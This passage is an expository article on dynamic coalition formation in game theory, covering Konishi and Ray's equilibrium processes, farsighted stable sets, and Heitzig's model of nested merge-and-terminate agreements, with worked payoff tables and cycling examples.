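| {1,2}, {3} | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| {2,3}, {1} | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Any other | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose all three players are together. Player 2 leaves, gets nothing for one period, and then forms a pair with player 3 and gets 4 per period. Leaving is better for player 2 than staying and getting 2 per period if player 2's discount factor is above ½. Player 3 got 2 before, but now has to choose between 1 and nothing. The total falls from 6 to 5, and two of the three players are worse off.

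The grand coalition is also unstable in a short-sighted analysis, but for a different reason, which is that players 1 and 2 could leave together and get 3 each. If the grand coalition would otherwise last, a patient player 1 would not leave with player 2, because player 2 would soon leave for player 3.

Konishi and Ray consider games without externalities and processes in which each partition always leads to the same next one and every path ends at the same partition. They prove that if the players are patient enough, this final partition must be core-stable. Conversely, any partition in the strict core can be the final one.

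In some games, this rules out full cooperation even though it gives the highest total. In Aumann and Dreze's game with values 0, 8 and 9, the grand coalition is not core-stable under equal shares, so patient players cannot all expect to end up in it.

### Can patience stop players from improving?

In another example from Konishi and Ray, two players have four possible agreements:

| Agreement | Player 1 | Player 2 | Who can change it |
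|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 0 | Both together, to b |
| b | 6 | 1 | Player 2 alone, to c |
| c | 0 | 2 | Both together, to d |
| d | 1 | 6 | Player 1 alone, to a |

Both players are better off under b than under a. But suppose they expect player 2 to move from b to c, where they will then stay. Moving to b would give player 1 a payoff of 6 once and 0 ever after, while staying at a gives 2 in every period. Player 1 refuses to move if δ exceeds ⅔. An impatient player would take the 6, so patience keeps the players at the worse agreement here.

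The same game has another equilibrium, in which the players cycle through all four agreements forever. If they are patient, the cycle is worth about 2.25 per period to each of them, more than either would get by staying at a or c. Which equilibrium they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

Pessimistic expectations can also end an agreement that is best for everyone. Suppose two players each get 1 per period while they cooperate. If one leaves, that player gets −1 and the other gets −5 for one period, and then both get 0. If both expect cooperation to end next period, with each equally likely to be the one who leaves, staying is worth 1 − 3δ and leaving now is worth −1. If δ is at least ⅔, each would therefore rather leave first, which confirms what both expected. They also do not start cooperating again, because that would be worth 1 − 3δ, which is then less than the 0 they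 get by staying apart.

Konishi and Ray prove that every equilibrium leads to the best outcome if all players have the same discount factor and always receive the same payoffs as each other.

In other games, players never settle. Recall the three players who each prefer a different partner and can form only pairs. Let the preferred partner be worth 1, the other partner a and being alone 0. If a is at most 1/(1 + δ), a new pair replaces the old one in every period. If a is higher, the probability of a change in each period is

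(1 − a)(1 − δ) / [δ(2a − 1)].

With a = 0.9 and δ = 0.9, a pair has about a 1.4% chance of breaking up each period, so it lasts 72 periods on average. A player with the less preferred partner could switch to the preferred one, but would then be the next to be abandoned, so switching is hardly worth the risk when the two partners are almost equally good.

These players base their decisions only on the current partition. *Dynamic coalitional equilibrium* (Vartiainen, 2011) shows that if players' moves can also depend on what happened earlier, Konishi and Ray's framework always has an equilibrium in which the players eventually stop moving.

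### What are farsighted stable sets?

Other researchers define farsighted stability without discounting or probabilities. One partition *farsightedly dominates* another if a chain of moves leads to it and everyone who takes part in a move prefers the final partition to the one they are leaving. A *farsighted stable set* is a set of partitions in which no member dominates another and every partition outside the set is dominated by some member. With equal shares in Aumann and Dreze's game, the only such set consists of the three partitions with a pair and a single player. Any two players would leave the grand coalition for 4 each, but the player left out of a pair cannot change anything alone, and neither partner would gain by switching. The total is therefore 8 instead of 9, even though everyone looks ahead. *Coalition Formation* (Ray and Vohra, 2013) covers both this approach and equilibrium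 processes like Konishi and Ray's.

An advantage of equilibrium processes is that they require players to agree about the future. Konishi and Ray show this by comparing them with Chwe's *largest consistent set*, which keeps a state if some possible reaction could deter each move away from it. In their example, three players get 2 each. Players 1 and 2 together, or player 3 alone, can move to a temporary state that leads either to (6, 6, 0) or to (1, 0, 6). The original state is in the largest consistent set because players 1 and 2 may fear the second result while player 3 fears the first. But they can't both be right, and in an equilibrium process they must agree on the probability p of the first result. Players 1 and 2 both gain by moving when p is above ⅓, and player 3 gains when p is below ⅔. At least one of these conditions always holds, so patient players do not stay in the original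 state.

### What if players can add to their agreements?

Coase's argument assumes that players can resume bargaining after a partial agreement. *A Theory of Gradual Coalition Formation* (1998) studies bargaining in which coalitions can renegotiate, and distinguishes models in which players continue bargaining after they implement an agreement from models in which they do not. In Aumann and Dreze's game, the total stays at 8 if two players form a pair and then have to stop, but if they can continue, they can admit player 3 and reach 9.

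Externalities complicate such bargaining because the value of an agreement depends on which agreements others sign later. Ray and Vohra (1999), in *A Theory of Endogenous Coalition Structures*, model the bargaining as a game of offers and replies and prove that it has an equilibrium in which players' strategies do not change over time. This equilibrium need not be efficient, as in the earlier public-good game, where some players gain by leaving the others to pay.

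Treaties between countries combine both features. Heitzig argues in *Efficiency in face of externalities when binding hierarchical agreements are possible* that farsighted players have to anticipate agreements between existing coalitions as well as between individuals. Much of the research on environmental treaties leaves this out, which may help explain its pessimistic conclusions.

### How do nested agreements work?

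Heitzig develops this idea in *Does the grand coalition form?*, the 2026 paper with the model of linked carbon markets. It values paths the way Konishi and Ray do, but players keep their old agreements when they sign a new one. If countries 1 and 2 link their markets and later sign an agreement with country 3, both agreements are in force, the first inside the second.

Players can change the agreements in two ways:

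- **Merge:** some of the current outermost coalitions sign a new agreement that covers them all. Every member has to consent.
- **Terminate:** players cancel an agreement, which also cancels every larger agreement that contains it. If countries 1 and 2 end their link, the agreement with country 3 ends too, because one of the parties that signed it no longer exists.

A termination is more limited than a split because a coalition can only go back to parts that signed earlier agreements. One member cannot withdraw while the rest stay together. Heitzig studies two rules for consent. Under *unanimous termination*, everyone in the outermost coalition must agree. Under *unilateral termination*, any one member of the cancelled agreement can end it.

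The members of a new agreement share the surplus it creates over the state without it, so the order of agreements matters. In one of Heitzig's examples, three identical players contribute to a public good. Each player's payoff is the total contribution minus half the square of their own contribution.

| Agreements | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
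| Players 1 and 2 | 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 10.5 |
| All three at once | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| Players 1 and 2 first, then all three | 4 | 4 | 5.5 | 13.5 |

The last two rows have the same partition and the same total, but in the last row player 3 was already getting 4.5 from the others' cooperation before joining. The surplus of 3 comes on top of that, so every player would prefer to join last.

A merge of all players raises everyone's payoff per period if full cooperation gives the highest total. A player may still not sign if they expect a better share by waiting.

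Heitzig places three conditions on the players' choices. First, a player consents to a move only if it is worth at least as much to them as what the negotiation would otherwise bring. Second, players do not make a move if some of the players who must consent to it can make another move that they all prefer, and any player can always choose to stay put. Third, if a move that meets these requirements is some player's favourite, it happens with positive probability.

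Heitzig supports these three conditions with a bargaining game. A randomly drawn player proposes a move, others can offer substitutes, and everyone affected then votes. A failed vote causes a short delay. As the delay shrinks to zero, equilibrium play satisfies all three conditions, and the players agree on the first proposal.

### Why does full cooperation last?

Once the players reach full cooperation, they never end it, however patient they are and whichever rule applies to terminations.

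Under unanimous termination, full cooperation cannot end once it is reached. It would end only if every player expected more from leaving than from staying. Their expected values would then add up to more than before, which is impossible because full cooperation already gives the highest possible total in every period.

Under unilateral termination, one player might gain at the others' expense, and the argument is different. Suppose players 1 and 2 have an agreement and then sign another with player 3. There are two ways to end full cooperation:

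- Someone cancels the agreement among all three. This restores the previous state, which every player had just agreed to leave because the merge was worth more.
- Player 1 or player 2 cancels the inner agreement, which leaves everyone alone. But the same player could have done this one step earlier, before player 3 joined. A player who preferred it would have done it then instead of signing.

This proof applies only if the players reach full cooperation. Under unilateral termination, they may avoid a merge because they expect someone to cancel it immediately.

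The result depends on the limits on termination. In Konishi and Ray's first example, player 2 left the grand coalition and formed a new pair with player 3. Under Heitzig's rules, player 2 could leave only by cancelling an agreement, and would not have signed it if cancelling it and pairing with player 3 was the better plan.

Heitzig also proves the converse, that players never settle in a state short of full cooperation, apart from a technical exception for ties under unilateral termination. If they stayed in such a state forever, nobody could hope for a better share by waiting, and a merge of all players would benefit everyone. The players therefore either reach full cooperation and keep it, or form and cancel smaller agreements forever.

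### When do players reach full cooperation?

Heitzig proves that they reach it in three cases.

**Impatient players who gain from every agreement.** If players care little about the future, nobody cancels an agreement that pays now, so they only merge. They reach full cooperation within n − 1 merges if δ is below

c / (2R + c).

R is the largest difference between two payoffs that the same player can receive. c is the lower of two numbers. The first is the smallest gain that any agreement gives one of its members. The second is the smallest share of a surplus multiplied by the smallest amount by which full cooperation raises the total.

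In the three-player example, the pair gives its members 0.5 each, and the second number is ⅓ × 3 = 1, so c is 0.5. Payoffs range from 2.5 to 5.5, so R is 3. The limit is 0.5/6.5, or about 0.08, so the players would have to value the next period at less than a thirteenth of the current one. The condition fails entirely in games such as the earlier public-good game, in which two players lose by forming a pair.

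With three players, the discount factor doesn't matter. To cycle without ever cooperating fully, they would have to form a pair, cancel it and form it again. This is impossible because both members must gain by forming the pair and at least one must gain by cancelling it, but the same player can't gain from both. Under unilateral termination, the proof again has to exclude some exact ties.

In Aumann and Dreze's game, for example, two players first form a pair and then admit player 3, and all three split equally only the additional 1 that this creates. The two would refuse to merge with player 3 at the start, because each player would then get only 3. Full cooperation therefore takes two steps and leaves player 3 with ⅓.

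Full cooperation can come about in several ways, with different payoffs. If every player prefers even the worst of these to the best state without full cooperation, nobody has a reason to hold out for anything else, and Heitzig proves that unanimous termination then leads to full cooperation at every discount factor. With fixed bargaining weights, it is enough that the order of agreements changes each player's relative position by less than that player's share of the smallest efficiency gain.

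This condition is also stricter than necessary. In the three-player example, a player can get 4.5 as an outsider but only 4 in the worst version of full cooperation, yet the players still reach full cooperation. Heitzig searched several hundred random versions each of a public-good game and a market with four firms. The condition failed in all of them, but the players reached full cooperation in every equilibrium the search found.

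In one of these markets, firm 4 earns 2.28 if nobody cooperates and 4.31 if all four firms form a cartel at once. If the other three form a cartel first, firm 4 earns 4.33, and then 4.97 when it joins them. Firm 4 therefore earns more by waiting, and full cooperation takes at most two steps. Full cooperation is the worst result for the cartel's customers. Heitzig has since changed the definition of a worthwhile move and has not yet repeated these searches.

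### Why does patience make the question harder?

Delay costs the players the difference between the total under full cooperation, V*, and the current total, V(x). Measured as a share of all future payoffs, one period of delay costs

(1 − δ)(V* − V(x)).

In the three-player example, the loss from staying alone for a period is 6, which on this scale is 0.6 if δ is 0.9 and 0.06 if δ is 0.99. But a better share lasts forever. Suppose a player could become the last to join by holding out for one period at 2.5. The player would then get 5.5 per period instead of 4.5, so holding out would be better if δ is above ⅔.

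Patient players therefore lose little by holding out for a better share, and since the total under full cooperation is fixed, one player can get more only if another gets less. Heitzig's proofs that full cooperation lasts do not depend on δ, because they use only the rules about who can cancel what. Proving that players reach full cooperation requires comparing what they gain by signing with what they might gain by waiting, which becomes harder as δ approaches 1.

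The total loss from delay is easier to predict. If players are certain to reach full cooperation eventually, the loss shrinks to zero as they become more patient. If there is some chance that they never reach it, part of the loss remains however patient they are.

In this model, the discount factor δ also rises when negotiations are faster or less likely to break down. Software that negotiates for its owners may need only seconds between agreements, whereas diplomats may need years, so Heitzig considers δ near 1 the relevant case for automated negotiation. Unilateral termination also seems realistic there, since software can stop carrying out an agreement, unless its owners have posted collateral or built some other safeguard.

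### Can players cycle forever?

Under an earlier definition in Heitzig's work, four players with δ = ½ could cycle forever. All four together earn 256. Without an agreement, player 3 earns 112 and player 4 earns 128. If players 1 and 2 form a pair while players 3 and 4 are separate, the pair takes over this income and earns 240. If players 3 and 4 then form a pair too, their pair earns 240 and the other earns nothing. In all other cases, coalitions earn 0.

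The table lists the four players' payoffs in order. The values are averages over the future, with later periods discounted.

| Partition | Payoffs now | Values in the cycle | Payoffs if all merge from here |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} | 0, 0, 112, 128 | 32, 32, 75.2, 84.8 | 4, 4, 116, 132 |
| {1,2}, {3}, {4} | 120, 120, 0, 0 | 64, 64, 38.4, 41.6 | 124, 124, 4, 4 |
| {1,2}, {3,4} | 0, 0, 120, 120 | 8, 8, 76.8, 83.2 | 4, 4, 124, 124 |
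| {1}, {2}, {3,4} | 0, 0, −8, 8 | 16, 16, 33.6, 46.4 | 64, 64, 56, 72 |

The players move from each row to the next and then back to the first. In the third row, players 1 and 2 cancel their agreement, although they gain nothing immediately. Their cancellation makes the other pair worthless, so players 3 and 4 cancel their agreement too, and players 1 and 2 can start again.

Merging all four players would raise everyone's current payoff in every row, but some player always prefers to continue the cycle. In the first row, players 1 and 2 would get 4 each from the merge, while the cycle is worth 32 to them. In the second row, players 3 and 4 refuse to merge for the same reason. The average total is 180, well below 256.

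In the revised paper, Heitzig withdraws the claim that this example is an equilibrium. The earlier definition compared a move with the value of the current state and did not count staying put as a choice. Under the new definition, players 3 and 4 can ask to stay in the first row, where their values are much higher than in the second. Since staying is their favourite option, it must happen with positive probability, so the players can no longer move on with certainty.

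The same reasoning excludes every cycle that follows a fixed schedule. A player's value has to return to its starting point after each round, so it can't rise at every step. At any step where it doesn't rise, the player would rather stay or do something else, and the third condition ensures that this preference has some chance of being acted on. Some later passages of the revised paper still describe the old example as a failure of full cooperation, but Heitzig's main conclusion is that nobody knows whether players could cycle at random.

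In simulations with noisy choices under unilateral termination, players spent up to 18% of their time in the old cycle when the noise was moderate. As the noise fell, this share dropped below 0.01%, and they spent almost all their time in full cooperation.

However, Heitzig's three conditions seem to allow a random version of the old cycle. In the old cycle, each move was certain and the discount factor was ½. Suppose instead that each move happens with probability q per period and the discount factor is 1/(1 + q). The players wait longer for each change but give more weight to later periods. These effects cancel exactly, so every state keeps its old value. If q is small enough, the players want the same moves as before, and those who would rather stay in the current state do so in most periods. If the old example satisfied the earlier definition, as Heitzig calculated, the new process satisfies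 the revised definition.

The players would then form and cancel pairs forever, even if they were very patient (with q = 0.01, for example, δ is about 0.99). The example is weak in the fourth row, where all four players gain by moving on but sometimes have to wait. The three conditions permit such pauses, but the bargaining game would not produce them, because nobody would propose to stay.

### Does it help to share long-run gains?

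Under the rule used so far, the members of an agreement share the gain in their current payoffs. Heitzig also considers a rule under which they share the gain in their long-run values, so each receives a fixed part of everything the agreement is expected to bring, including its effects on later negotiations.

Under this rule, if full cooperation would last, a merge of all players raises everyone's long-run value as well as their current payoff. If it is also true that no agreement ever lowers the combined long-run value of its members, the players are certain to reach full cooperation within n − 1 merges. This holds for every discount factor and both termination rules, because nobody has a reason to cancel an agreement.

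That condition is hard to meet when outsiders benefit from an agreement. In the three-player example, suppose everyone expects all three to merge in the next period. If players 1 and 2 form a pair first, they get 6 together now and 8 per period later. If they don't, they get 5 now and 9 per period later. Forming the pair therefore lowers their combined long-run value if δ is above ½. In general, when everyone expects full cooperation in the next period, the members must capture a large enough share of the total gain from their agreement. The required share grows with their patience and bargaining weight.

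Without this condition, the rule still helps patient players under unanimous termination, because a cycle can then survive only if payoffs within it vary widely. As δ approaches 1, the variation must grow at least in proportion to 1/(1 − δ), unless the players also move through the cycle more and more slowly. This factor is ten times as large at δ = 0.99 as at δ = 0.9. Limits on payments between members would rule out such a cycle, but could also prevent members from sharing long-run gains as the rule requires.
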